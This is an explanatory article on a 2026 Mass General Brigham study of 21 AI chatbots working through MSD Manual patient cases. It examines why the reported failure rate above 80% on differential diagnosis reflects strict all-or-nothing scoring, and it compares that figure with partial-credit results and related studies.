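# The 2026 Mass General Brigham study of AI chatbots and early diagnosis

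## What was the study, and what did it report?

In April 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network, published a test of how well AI chatbots work through patient cases. The chatbots usually named the right illness once they had the examination findings and test results. They did much worse at the start of a case, when a doctor has only a few facts and must list the conditions that could explain them. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis. By the study's strictest measure, the chatbots failed to produce a correct one more than 80% of the time.

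*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) was published in *JAMA Network Open*, an open-access medical journal, on 13 April 2026. The lead author, Arya Rao, is an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School. The corresponding author, Marc Succi, is a radiologist in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital and an associate professor at Harvard, according to his Mass General Brigham staff profile, *Marc Succi, MD*. Succi founded and directs the MESH Incubator, the group inside the hospital network that led the study. MESH, short for Medically Engineered Solutions in Healthcare, dates back to 2016, according to Mass General Brigham's *Everything You Need to Know About MESH Core 2024*. The group ran a similar test on an early version of ChatGPT in 2023, and the new paper is the follow-up.

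The result drew attention well outside medicine, mostly because so many people already take their symptoms to a chatbot. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center that June. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, a quarter used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of the health users called the information at least somewhat helpful. A poll by Gallup and the West Health policy group, published in the same month as the study, found that 25% of Americans used AI for health information, mainly alongside ordinary care. But *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cited an estimate from the same research that about 14 million people had skipped a visit to a provider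 because of an AI's response.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026), OpenAI announced a health section inside ChatGPT and said that hundreds of millions of people ask the chatbot health and wellness questions each week. Rao and colleagues cite that launch, along with health announcements from Anthropic and Google, as examples of companies marketing AI chatbots for use with patients.

### What kind of AI this was

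A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and answers in ordinary language. That text can include medical journals and hospital websites, as well as social media and question-and-answer forums, as The Philadelphia Inquirer points out. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An LLM works only from what someone types or uploads, so it cannot feel an abdomen or notice that a patient looks grey.

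All 21 models in the study were general models as the companies sell them, without medical tuning, web search or other tools. Succi expected people to object to that choice and defended it in an interview, Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026). He said patients are far more likely to open ChatGPT or Claude than a specialised medical model, and so are most primary care doctors, who lack the infrastructure to run specialised ones. That seems a good reason to test general models first. But the results apply only to the models on their own, and a hospital product that adds medical guidelines and a search tool to one of them could do better.

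### How a doctor gets to a diagnosis

A doctor usually starts a medical visit by taking a history, asking what is wrong, when it began, what medicines the patient takes and which illnesses run in the family. A physical examination follows. By then the doctor normally has a differential diagnosis, which is the set of conditions that could explain the symptoms and have not yet been ruled out. Blood tests and scans then make some of these conditions more likely and others less likely. When one condition accounts for the findings, it becomes the final diagnosis, and the doctor plans the treatment, known as management.

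Diagnosis in real visits is less orderly than that. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a standard American account written by an expert committee for the National Academies, describes it as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, ask whether they know enough, and repeat the process if they don't. They often begin treatment before they are certain, and the patient's response provides further evidence.

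The committee also explains why the early list matters for testing. To choose a test well and interpret its result, a clinician needs a sense of how likely the disease is before testing, which the committee calls the pre-test probability. A positive HIV screening test in a patient at very low risk may well be a false alarm, and the committee cites studies in which people mistook such a result for an infection.

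Breathlessness, for example, accounts for roughly 5% of emergency visits, according to StatPearls (2026), an online reference for clinicians. Chest infections such as pneumonia cause 20% to 26% of these cases and heart failure 15% to 28%. Flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition common in smokers, cause 13% to 18%, and asthma 13% to 15%. A blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), which can be fatal, causes fewer than 5%.

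Dezube, in *Dyspnea* (the medical word for breathlessness), sets out what to do with such a patient. The article belongs to the MSD Manual, the medical reference that also supplied the study's cases. Every patient gets a pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates oxygen in the blood. Nearly all get a chest X-ray, and most adults get an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. After that the route depends on what the doctor suspects:

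| What the doctor suspects | What the doctor orders next |
|---|---|
| Heart attack, strong suspicion | Blood tests for markers of heart damage |
| Clot in the lung, low risk | A D-dimer blood test; a normal result effectively rules the clot out |
| Clot in the lung, moderate or high risk, no clear answer from X-ray and tracing | A CT scan of the blood vessels, or a scan comparing air flow and blood flow in the lungs |

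Doctors suspect a clot largely because of the patient's history, such as a recent operation, a long journey, a painful calf or use of the contraceptive pill. A doctor who leaves a clot off the list of possible diagnoses has no reason to order the D-dimer test or the scan. Routine checks may not reveal the clot, because a normal oxygen reading does not rule one out and, as Dezube warns, a fit person with a clot may be only mildly short of breath.

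A list of possible diagnoses can also be too long or full of the wrong ones. Succi told Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, that a doctor who starts from the wrong list and still reaches the right answer may have run "20 extra tests" on the way. He gave Medical Economics the example of a stroke patient who waits an extra hour while someone works through possibilities that should never have been listed. He thinks a correct final diagnosis doesn't excuse a bad start, which is hard to dispute in emergency medicine. But the study did not measure delays or needless tests. The models received the next batch of findings regardless of what they had listed, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

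### Why the authors distrusted exam scores

Much of the best-known evidence that LLMs are good at medicine comes from exams. Salisbury (2026) notes in *AI medical chatbots*, published in *The BMJ*, that ChatGPT has scored above 95% on the US Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors take to qualify for practice. Rao and colleagues can see why researchers like such exams, which are easy to obtain, standardised and simple to score, but they argue that the exams "fundamentally misrepresent the demands of clinical reasoning". In a clinic, doctors get the facts piece by piece. They have to decide what to do next without knowing how the case ends, then revise that decision when a result comes back. A multiple-choice question that supplies the relevant facts in one paragraph tests very little of this. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, Succi compared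 such exams with an open-book test.

Rao and colleagues also doubt that newer medical benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, are realistic or measure what they should, because by their account LLMs generate the test cases and scoring rubrics. They wanted a single score for the whole course of a case that a model could not raise by excelling at one stage while doing poorly at another.

Other research supports the worry that good test results do not carry over into practice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. It found that models with strong benchmark results gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers when people used them for self-diagnosis, and that participants were better off with an online search or their own judgment. Salisbury also reports a study in which chatbots reached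 the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when they interacted with real people.

These findings concern a different weakness from the one the Boston team studied. A layperson may leave out the important symptom or misunderstand the reply. Rao and colleagues used no patients and gave the models clear case descriptions by medical experts, so their test isolates the suspicion that the models reason worse when they have less information. Their substitute for the licensing exam is still a written test with an answer key, made up of teaching cases with multiple-choice questions that may have several correct answers. It resembles a clinic in the order in which the facts arrive and in covering the whole visit, from the first list of possible diagnoses to treatment. In other respects, it is closer to the exams they criticise than their introduction might suggest.

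### The main results

The team tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 vignettes, which are written patient cases for teaching or testing. Each model went through the cases three times, giving 258 responses per pass and 16,254 across all models. The questions covered differential diagnosis (the first list of possible conditions), diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and a miscellaneous group. Rao and colleagues found the models weakest on differential diagnosis and strongest on final diagnosis. Newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company. Reasoning models, which are built to work through intermediate steps before answering, beat the rest on both average accuracy and PrIME-LLM, the study's new summary score that rewards even performance across the five kinds of question. The gap between differential and final diagnosis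 remained in both newer models and reasoning models.

The 80% figure is the study's failure rate, which counts any answer that was not completely correct as a failure, so a list that missed one condition scored the same as a list with nothing right on it. Hall reports that every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. The study's other measure, accuracy, gives credit for partly right answers, and the same models averaged between 81% and 90% on it across all questions. The study does not show that chatbots are hopeless at the start of a case, though readers who see only the 80% figure will probably think it does.

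Rao and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that current LLMs "cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised patient-facing clinical decision-making". The word "unsupervised" matters because they do not ask doctors to stop using these systems. They want a doctor to check a model's output before it affects anyone's care, which is known as keeping a human in the loop. They think the most responsible role for the models at present is supervised work on tasks with little uncertainty. Succi's examples in Medical Economics were visit notes, summaries, plain-language explanations for patients and billing. Rao and colleagues are most critical of vendors, arguing that good performance on final diagnoses can make a general-purpose chatbot look ready for patients when it is not.

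No doctors sat the test, and Rao and colleagues say that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. They still compare the two in their discussion, writing that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" and refine their lists as they learn more, while LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". That may well be true, and some of the researchers diagnose patients for a living. But the claim about clinicians rests on their general knowledge of how doctors work, since the study has no data on how physicians would have scored on the same 29 cases under the same rule.

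## What were the models asked to do, step by step?

The 29 vignettes came from the case studies on the website of the MSD Manual, known in the US and Canada as the Merck Manual. Independent specialists write these cases, other experts review them before publication, and anyone can work through them online. Rao and colleagues used the version from January 2025. The group had already tested an early ChatGPT on all 36 cases then on the site, in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Chai and Zomorrodi also found 36 cases when they tested three models on the same collection, in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025). The methods section of the 2026 paper gives no reason for the drop to 29.

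The Manual's cases follow the same pattern, so one example shows the kind of task the models were given, whether or not it was among the 29 cases in the study.

### One case from beginning to end

Merck Manuals' *Left-sided Abdominal Pain in a 45-yr-old Man* opens in an emergency department. The man has had pain low on the left side of his abdomen for six hours. It began in his flank and runs down towards his groin. It comes and goes but is intense while it lasts. He feels slightly sick, and his urine looks dark, though passing it doesn't hurt. Some details could suggest other diagnoses, since the pain started straight after a swim and, several days earlier, his son ran into his left side during a game of football.

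The review of systems comes next. It is a head-to-toe checklist of symptoms that doctors use to avoid missing anything. The man has no fever, chills or weight loss. His bowels are normal, he has no appetite, and his lower back sometimes hurts after hard exercise. The past medical history follows, then the physical examination. The findings in Merck Manuals include a temperature of 37°C, a pulse of 99, a blood pressure of 150/90 and a body mass index of 40.7. His abdomen is soft and does not hurt even when pressed deeply. He has no tenderness over the kidneys, his testes are normal, and a rectal examination shows no blood.

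The reader now has to answer a question for the first time. The question in Merck Manuals is which of the listed conditions "cannot be excluded based on history and physical examination in this patient", and the reader may choose more than one. The second question is about what to do next, and it also allows several answers.

The case then gives what Merck Manuals calls the "results of appropriate testing". The urine contains 20 to 25 red blood cells per microscope field, far more than it should, and shows no sign of infection. The blood count and kidney function are normal. The reader next sees images from CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, then picks the most likely diagnosis, and can choose only one this time. The treatment question that follows again allows several choices.

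The case ends with four follow-up questions. The first, in Merck Manuals, is about the most likely composition of "this patient's ureteral stone", which reveals the diagnosis. The man has a stone in the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. According to the closing explanation in Merck Manuals, a stable, comfortable patient with a stone smaller than 1 cm can go home with painkillers, tablets to help the stone pass and a strainer to catch it.

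The study's five kinds of question came from this sequence. Four match stages of the visit: differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis and management. The fifth, miscellaneous, includes the follow-up questions, which Rao and colleagues described in 2023 as testing medical knowledge relevant to the case but not necessarily specific to the patient. For example, a student could answer the stone composition question from a textbook without having met the patient.

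Other Merck Manuals cases add steps. *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man* has two diagnosis steps with further tests between them. *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* and *Syncope in an 80-yr-old Woman* (syncope means fainting) both have a step for essential immediate action before the main round of tests.

### The wording of the differential question

The wording of the differential question hardly changes across these four cases, and in each one it comes after the examination. In the chest pain case, for example, the model has already been given the findings from Merck Manuals that the man's lungs are clear, his heart sounds are normal and pressing on his chest does not bring on the pain, so only the test results are missing. In the press release from Mass General Brigham, Rao said that the models struggle at the "open-ended start of a case", when there isn't much information. That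 is right compared with the end of the case, but it may lead people to picture someone typing only "my stomach hurts" into a chatbot, which is far less than the models had.

Most people at home could not supply much of this information. Someone asking a chatbot about chest pain, for example, would not have findings from a stethoscope exam. The study's early stage therefore comes later than when patients usually turn to a chatbot, and it includes better information than they would have. The study has no results for that earlier point.

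The phrase "cannot be excluded" means that a model must select every option on the Manual's list that the findings have not ruled out. The order doesn't matter, so a model gets no credit for putting the right illness first. By contrast, a doctor asked for a differential diagnosis will normally name a handful of conditions, starting with the most likely or the most dangerous.

Each case's author also decides when an unlikely condition counts as excluded. In the weight loss case, for example, the patient has low blood pressure and a fast pulse, which sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can cause. According to the feedback in Merck Manuals, sepsis is still ruled out because his illness came on slowly and he has no fever. Most doctors would probably agree, but those facts only make sepsis unlikely, and a cautious reader who kept it on the list until a blood test came back would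 get the question wrong. The failure rate gives no partial credit, so one such disagreement is enough to fail the whole answer.

### How the models kept track of a case

Rao and colleagues reached 18 of the 21 models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The models did not retain earlier API requests, so the team's software sent each new request with a standing instruction that defined the clinical task, all the earlier prompts and all the model's earlier answers. The researchers used the ordinary web page for the other three models, GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro and GPT-o3-Mini, and entered each part of the case in turn within one continuous session. They kept the default settings, switched off web search wherever a model offered it, and left optional reasoning settings off.

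A model's earlier mistakes therefore stayed in the conversation. If it left a kidney stone off its list, that list was still there when it received the scans. But it received the scans no matter how badly it had answered.

The test results in the Manual's cases don't depend on what the model asks for, although Succi's description to TechTarget makes it sound as though they do. He said that the model has to "order its own lab test" and work out a diagnosis from what comes back. In fact, everyone who works through the kidney stone case gets the same urine result and CT scans, even if they ordered neither. A model could not miss the stone by failing to order a scan, so the study can show that an early list was poor but not how much harm it would have done later.

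Chai and Zomorrodi instead gave their models the correct answers to all earlier questions before asking each new one. This separates the stages, because a wrong list cannot affect the treatment plan. The Boston design is closer to practice, where doctors have to build on their earlier judgments, but it makes the later scores harder to interpret. A bad treatment answer might come from poor knowledge of treatments or from a wrong diagnosis two steps before.

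The team used plain prompts, and more elaborate ones might have changed the result. Chai and Zomorrodi tested a technique called MedPrompt, which shows a model worked examples with the reasoning written out, then asks the question several times with the options in a different order. It helped a great deal with choosing tests, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 46.5% to 71.5%. But on the differential diagnosis, the same model fell from 62.3% to 47.6%, and ChatGPT-4o fell from 68.6% to below 60%. Both models were also among the 21 in the Mass General Brigham study. These are older systems and this is only one technique, but the experiment gives little reason to think that more elaborate prompts would have produced much better early differential diagnoses.

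### Did the models see the answer options?

On the Manual's website, a reader picks from a list of conditions. It is unclear whether the models were also given that list. Rao and colleagues state that they gave the questions "exactly as presented in the MSD Manual", which suggests that they included the options. They also state that the scorers mapped each model's "free-text output to the predefined multiple-choice answer options", which sounds more like each model wrote its own list. The two statements are compatible, because a chatbot that has the options will still usually reply in sentences.

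The models probably saw the answer options. In all four cases described above, the differential question contains the words "which of the following", which make little sense without a list. The 2023 study also suggests this. Its researchers copied the cases straight into ChatGPT, and their example of the scoring is a question about whether each test on a list suits the patient, with a point for every item on which ChatGPT agreed with the Manual. Succi did tell TechTarget that the model "has to form its own differential", but descriptions of methods in interviews tend to be imprecise, and his account of the test ordering was too. Chai and Zomorrodi, for comparison, state explicitly that they included the answer choices.

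If the models saw the options, their task was to go down a list written by an expert and decide which conditions to keep. A failed answer would then mean that a model kept at least one condition the Manual rejects or dropped at least one the Manual keeps. This would test judgment but not recall. The study would contain no evidence on whether a chatbot can think of a blood clot when nobody has mentioned one, which is the ability that matters most to a patient at home. It would also be wrong to say that the models failed to "generate" or "come up with" a differential diagnosis.

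If the models did not see the options, they had to write their own list, which the students then compared with the Manual's. A sensible answer could fail because it left out a remote possibility that the Manual includes, and a reasonable suggestion that the Manual omits might earn no credit. The failure rate would partly measure how well a model predicts the Manual's options, so a very high rate would be much less surprising. The good results at the end of the case would look more impressive, since a model would have named the illness without being given options.

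The 80% figure reflects worse on the models under the first reading, because sorting a visible list is easier. Anyone who cites the figure as evidence about clinical reasoning is assuming one of these readings, usually without realizing it.

### Three runs, 258 questions and nine students

Each model went through the 29 cases three times, starting afresh each time, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. The 21 models made 63 runs in total and gave 16,254 responses. That works out to 258 questions per run, or about nine per case, though the kidney stone case has eight.

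Three of the 21 models could not read images, and the researchers did not score them on questions that required it. The total of 16,254 still divides evenly by 21, so it presumably counts every question put to every model, including those whose answers nobody scored.

The paper's main text has no breakdown of the 258 by type, so the number of differential questions has to come from elsewhere. Chai and Zomorrodi counted how many of their 36 cases contained each kind of task, leaving out questions about images:

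| Task | Cases that include it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 |
| Essential immediate steps | 12 |
| Relevant diagnostic testing | 21 |
| Final diagnosis | 33 |
| Treatment | 32 |

Every case had a differential question, and the four cases described above have one each. If the same is true of all 29, the study's best-known finding is based on 29 questions, about 11% of the total. Each model answered them three times, giving 87 answers, but repeating a question provides much less information than asking a different one. In any single run, one question changes a model's failure rate by about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the models did badly by the study's strict rule, but it is weak evidence that one good model did better than another on these questions.

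The number of follow-up questions also helps explain the models' high overall accuracy of 81% to 90%. Follow-ups make up half of the questions in the kidney stone case and nearly as large a share in several others, so the overall scores probably depend a good deal on general medical knowledge, such as what kidney stones are made of.

Nine medical students, all co-authors, marked the answers against the Manual's answer keys. Only one student marked each answer, probably because the workload was already large, at 1,806 answers per student if divided evenly. Different students usually marked a model's three attempts at a case.

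The 2023 study was more careful on this point. Two people independently scored every answer by entering ChatGPT's choices into the Manual's web pages, and Rao and colleagues reported that the two never disagreed. That is encouraging for the newer study, since its cases and keys are of the same kind. But the newer study's rule is stricter, giving full credit only if an answer explicitly included every correct option and excluded every wrong one. If a model wrote that an injured spleen was "possible, though much less likely", one student might count the spleen as included and another might not. The 2026 paper's main text has no figure for how often two students would have agreed, and its methods section does not mention hiding the models' names from the people marking the answers.

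The models' overall accuracy barely changed from one run to the next, with a standard error of no more than 0.02. This is some indirect evidence that the students marked with similar strictness, since the runs would probably have differed more if some students had been much harsher than others. But an average over 258 questions could still hide a lot of disagreement about 29 of them, and disagreement seems most likely on the differential questions, which have several correct answers.

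### How close the test comes to a real visit

The best thing about the design is that a model had to answer before it was given the test results. The answer keys were written before the study began, by people with no stake in how any chatbot performed. Anyone with access to the same models could repeat the test and mark it the same way.

The cases are much tidier than real patients. The description of the man with the kidney stone, for example, already includes clear answers to questions about his urine and bowels. Getting those facts from a person in pain is a large part of a doctor's work, and the models didn't have to do it. They also couldn't ask follow-up questions, as a doctor torn between two conditions often would. Chai and Zomorrodi add that the Manual's cases lack the gaps and contradictions of real medical records, and the 2023 paper describes the cases as classic presentations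 of disease. A model that struggles with these cases would probably not do better with a confused patient and a missing medication list.

Rao and colleagues say that their results reflect "baseline longitudinal clinical reasoning rather than maximal achievable performance", where "longitudinal" means over the whole course of a case. They deliberately left out search, treatment guidelines and calculators so that they could compare the models on equal terms. This is a sound reason, and a later study that adds the tools will need a baseline. But the results describe chatbots without some of their usual tools, and many patients use one with web search on.

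The baseline argument does less to address the concern that the models may have read the cases before, since all the material is public. In 2023, the group found that 34 of the 36 cases had been online before September 2021, when the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended. The models in the new study are all more recent, so their developers had years to collect the same pages. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this earlier exposure.

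In the 2023 paper, the group called the question "immaterial". They argued that the Manual's answers represent the standard of care, so a model ought to match them however it learned to do so. That reasoning suits a test of whether a chatbot gives correct advice about these particular patients, but it is poorly suited to a study of how models cope with incomplete information, because a model that recognises the case already has the rest of the information.

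Prior exposure to the cases should raise scores, so it is a poor explanation for the models' trouble with the early list. But it could have inflated their scores on the final diagnosis. The Manual's closing explanation names the kidney stone in ordinary prose, which developers collect in bulk. The correct choices for the differential question are part of an interactive quiz and may be less likely to end up in training data. If so, some of the gap in scores between the early list and the final diagnosis comes from what the models had read. The team could have checked this by adding a few newly written cases, but all 29 came from the Manual.

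## What does a failure rate above 80% measure?

The failure rate counts partly correct answers as failures. An answer passed only if it included every option in the Manual's key and no others.

Two summaries of the study, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) and 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, report failure rates above 80% for every model on the differential questions. In the body of the paper, Rao and colleagues describe these rates a little more loosely, as "often exceeding 0.80", and they give the figures for individual models in a supplementary table. Failure rates for testing, management and the miscellaneous questions fell between those for the differential and those for the final diagnosis, which were below 40%.

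Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* adds that the rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. That may mean very little. Rao and colleagues also broke the failure rates down by the patient's age and sex, and splitting 29 cases by age leaves few in each group. If a group had only four differential questions, a model that fails 80% of such questions overall would have about a 41% chance of failing all four.

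The definition in the paper's main text also doesn't make clear how the three runs count toward the failure rate. If a model gets a question fully right twice and makes a mistake the third time, that could count as one failure in three, or the whole question could count as failed because the model's average on it was below 100%. The second method would give higher failure rates.

### The same answers with partial credit

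The overall accuracy of 81% to 90% includes partial credit and covers all five kinds of question. The main text charts accuracy for each kind but doesn't give the numbers. The research team at the health newsletter Peter Attia MD put accuracy at about 75% for differential diagnosis and about 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management.

The two measures together show roughly how bad a failed list was. If a model averaged 75% on the differential questions and failed 80% of them, its lists for the other 20% were perfect and contributed 20 points to the average. The remaining 55 points came from the failed lists, which were therefore about 69% right on average. If the model failed every list, the failed lists averaged 75%. The 75% is approximate, so these numbers are too, but a typical failed list was probably around 70% right, and few can have been worthless.

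Rao and colleagues also used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how accuracy on each kind of question differed from a baseline. The baseline was diagnostic testing, according to HealthDay. Accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on differential questions and 13 points higher on final diagnosis questions, a gap of 21 points. The gap in failure rates between the same two kinds of question is more than 40 points for every model.

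The gap between differential and final diagnosis also appears in studies of the Manual's cases that gave partial credit, so strict scoring did not create it. In the group's 2023 test of ChatGPT, Rao and colleagues found an accuracy of 60.3% on differential questions and 76.9% on final diagnosis. Chai and Zomorrodi found a larger gap, with their three models scoring 62% to 72% on the differential at their best settings and 97% to 98% on the final diagnosis. Those models did worse at choosing tests than at the differential, with best scores of 39% to 51%. The differential was therefore harder than the final diagnosis in all three studies, but whether it is the hardest stage seems to depend on how researchers set up and score the test.

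A common summary of the result mixes the two measures. Medical Economics, for example, reports that the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and failed the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The 90% looks like a partial-credit figure, because under the strict rule every model would have to fail fewer than 10% of the final diagnosis questions, and the published upper limit for that failure rate is 40%.

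### Why long lists nearly always fail

A simple calculation, which does not come from the paper, illustrates how a model can be mostly right and still fail nearly every list.

Suppose a question offers ten conditions, and a model must keep or reject each one. If it is right 75% of the time on each condition and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right (0.75¹⁰), so it would fail about 94% of such questions. Even if it were right 90% of the time, a good score in most exams, it would get all ten right on only about 35% of questions.

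In general, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* to the power of *n*, where *p* is the chance of judging one option correctly and *n* is the number of options:

| Number of separate decisions | 75% right on each | 85% right on each | 90% right on each | 95% right on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 6% | 20% | 35% | 60% |

A final diagnosis question belongs in the top row because it usually has one right answer. A model that picks that answer 90% of the time passes 90% of the time. On a ten-option list where every option must be judged correctly, a model that is right about each option 90% of the time would fail about two times in three. Some of the difference between the two failure rates therefore comes from the form of the questions, and would appear even if the models reasoned equally well at both stages.

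The real chance of a perfect list is probably higher than the table suggests, because mistakes tend to cluster. A model that is too cautious about one patient may keep three wrong conditions on one list, whereas the same three mistakes spread over three patients would spoil three lists. The failure rate also depends on the number of options, which the paper's main text doesn't give. Chai and Zomorrodi use ten to illustrate their own scoring. With five options, a model that was right about each option 75% of the time would fail 76% of the lists, so a failure rate above 80% does not depend on very long lists.

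A failure rate above 80% is roughly what one should expect from a partial-credit score of about 75%. It is mostly the same finding on a stricter scale rather than a second piece of bad news.

The harsher scale also makes progress hard to see. The partial-credit figures rose from 60.3% for the ChatGPT of January 2023 to about 75% for the 21 newer models, although Succi told Medical Economics that differential diagnosis had not improved much in the three years since the group's first study. If the two studies scored answers in the same way, the share of wrong decisions fell by more than a third. The 2023 paper reported no failure rate, but by the ten-option arithmetic the rate would have fallen only from roughly 99% to 94%. Later improvements would have a much larger effect on the failure rate. A model that improved from 90% to 98% accuracy on each decision would cut its failure rate from 65%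 to 18%.

### One invented answer under three rules

In an invented example, a woman becomes short of breath ten days after a hip replacement. The question lists ten conditions, and six are correct under the answer key: a clot in the lung, pneumonia, heart failure, a heart attack, anaemia from blood loss, and partial collapse of a lung. The other four, including asthma, are incorrect. Her final diagnosis is a clot in the lung.

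A model selects five of the six correct conditions, leaving out anaemia, and rejects the four wrong options. This answer fails under the strict rule. In their 2023 study, Rao and colleagues gave a point for every decision that matched the key, so the same answer would score nine out of ten. Chai and Zomorrodi counted only how many of the correct conditions a model found, so it would score five out of six, or 83%.

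The same three rules give these results for other answers to the question:

| The model's answer | Strict rule, as in the failure rate | Share of decisions that match the key | Share of correct conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the six on the key | Pass | 100% | 100% |
| Five of the six, anaemia missing | Fail | 90% | 83% |
| Five of the six, clot missing | Fail | 90% | 83% |
| All six, plus asthma | Fail | 90% | 100% |
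| All ten options | Fail | 60% | 100% |
| The clot and nothing else | Fail | 50% | 17% |

The second and third answers get the same marks in every column. A doctor who followed the second list would still look for the clot and could find the anaemia on a routine blood count, but one who followed the third might send the woman home with a clot that could kill her. Critics of the 80% figure can fairly object that the strict rule doesn't reflect this difference, but partial credit doesn't either. The scoring would have to give more weight to dangerous conditions, which none of these three studies did.

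The table also shows how partial credit can overstate a model's ability. A model could keep all ten conditions without any reasoning and still get full marks for finding the correct ones. Scoring every decision to keep or reject a condition is better, but tossing a coin for each one would still score 50% on average. If the 2026 team gave partial credit the same way as in 2023, the models' score of about 75% on the differential is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

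Partial credit may inflate the models' scores on the final diagnosis even more. If a model has to pick one illness out of ten and picks the wrong one, it has kept an illness it should have rejected and rejected the one it should have kept. It still matches the key on the other eight, so it would score 80%. If the students scored final diagnoses this way, a model could fail 30% of them and still have an accuracy of 94%. The 21-point gap would then understate how much better the models did at the end of the case, whereas the failure rates overstate it. The main text does not explain how the students calculated partial credit, so the size of the real difference is uncertain.

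### Whether the true illness was on the list

An answer can fail even if it includes the patient's actual illness. Four of the five failed answers in the table include the clot. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that the illness was missing from the list in 80% of cases, though the Becker's Hospital Review headline that chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time is easy to misread that way. The study's main text does not report how often the illness was missing, and nobody can work it out from the published averages, because a list can match the key on nine conditions out of ten and still omit the patient's actual illness.

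Other researchers have measured this directly, though with different cases. epocrates, a news and reference service for clinicians, describes a study in *Science* that gave OpenAI's o1 model 143 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. The list included either the correct diagnosis or a near miss in 97.9%. The *Science* study and the Boston study give very different impressions of early diagnosis by AI, and much of the difference may come from what the researchers counted as a success.

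Older models also did fairly well by this measure. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4's ten-item lists included the correct diagnosis in 340 of 392 published cases (86.7%). The figure was 68.6% for Google's Bard and 54.6% for Meta's LLaMA2.

This way of scoring has the opposite fault to the strict rule, because it doesn't penalize wrong entries. A model could pad its list with far-fetched diseases without lowering its score, but a doctor who took every entry seriously would order a great many tests. The three older models together made 11,698 suggestions, of which physicians accepted 823 as correct. Most of the rest were bound to be wrong, since a list of ten possible illnesses for a patient with one illness has at least nine wrong entries.

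None of these figures can replace the missing one, because the cases were different and, in the Boston study, a model probably sorted conditions that the Manual had already listed. The figures do show that a model can have the right illness on its list most of the time and still be far from matching an expert's list exactly.

### Is the strict rule a fair one?

The best argument for the rule is that the errors it penalizes can do serious harm. Chai and Zomorrodi cite an estimate that misdiagnosis leaves about 795,000 Americans dead or permanently disabled every year. If a list gets nine other conditions right but omits the clot, the woman who has it may never get the scan she needs. Needless entries also do harm, by causing the extra tests and delays that worry Succi.

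There is also a practical argument for requiring a fully correct list, because someone who receives a list that is 75% right cannot tell which 75%. The failure rate measures how often the person could not have used the list as it stood, which is reasonable to want to know about a product that companies market to patients. The rule is also hard to game, since a model cannot pass by keeping every option or naming only one, and guessing rarely produces a perfect list.

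However, the rule cannot distinguish a slightly imperfect list from a dangerous one. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* raises a similar concern about its own scoring, which accepted only an exact match with the reference diagnosis. A model that named the right family of diseases but the wrong member scored zero. The paper acknowledges that such an answer could still have helped a patient by prompting a referral or a genetic test, and that its scoring may therefore have underestimated both the models and the doctors tested. The Boston study scored a list rather than a single diagnosis, but the same concern applies, because a list that included the clot and omitted anaemia would still have sent the woman for the right scan.

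The rule also combines two faults that need opposite fixes. A model that keeps every condition and a model that names only the most likely one would both have a failure rate of 100%. A hospital would want to know which fault a model had, because the first would waste money and time while the second would miss diseases.

Marking is a smaller problem. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who reviewed the paper for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, thinks using medical students as markers introduced some subjectivity. If students misread one option in every fifty, they would wrongly fail about 18% of flawless ten-option lists. That would be a serious flaw in a comparison of two excellent models, but it is far too small to produce a failure rate above 80%, so the models must have made most of these errors themselves.

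The most important thing missing is a score from doctors to compare with the figure. By the same arithmetic as before, a doctor who agreed with the Manual on nine conditions out of ten would fail about 65% of ten-option lists, but nobody would conclude from this that the doctor was unsafe. Experienced doctors might do much better than that on these 29 cases, or they might disagree with the answer key nearly as often as the models did.

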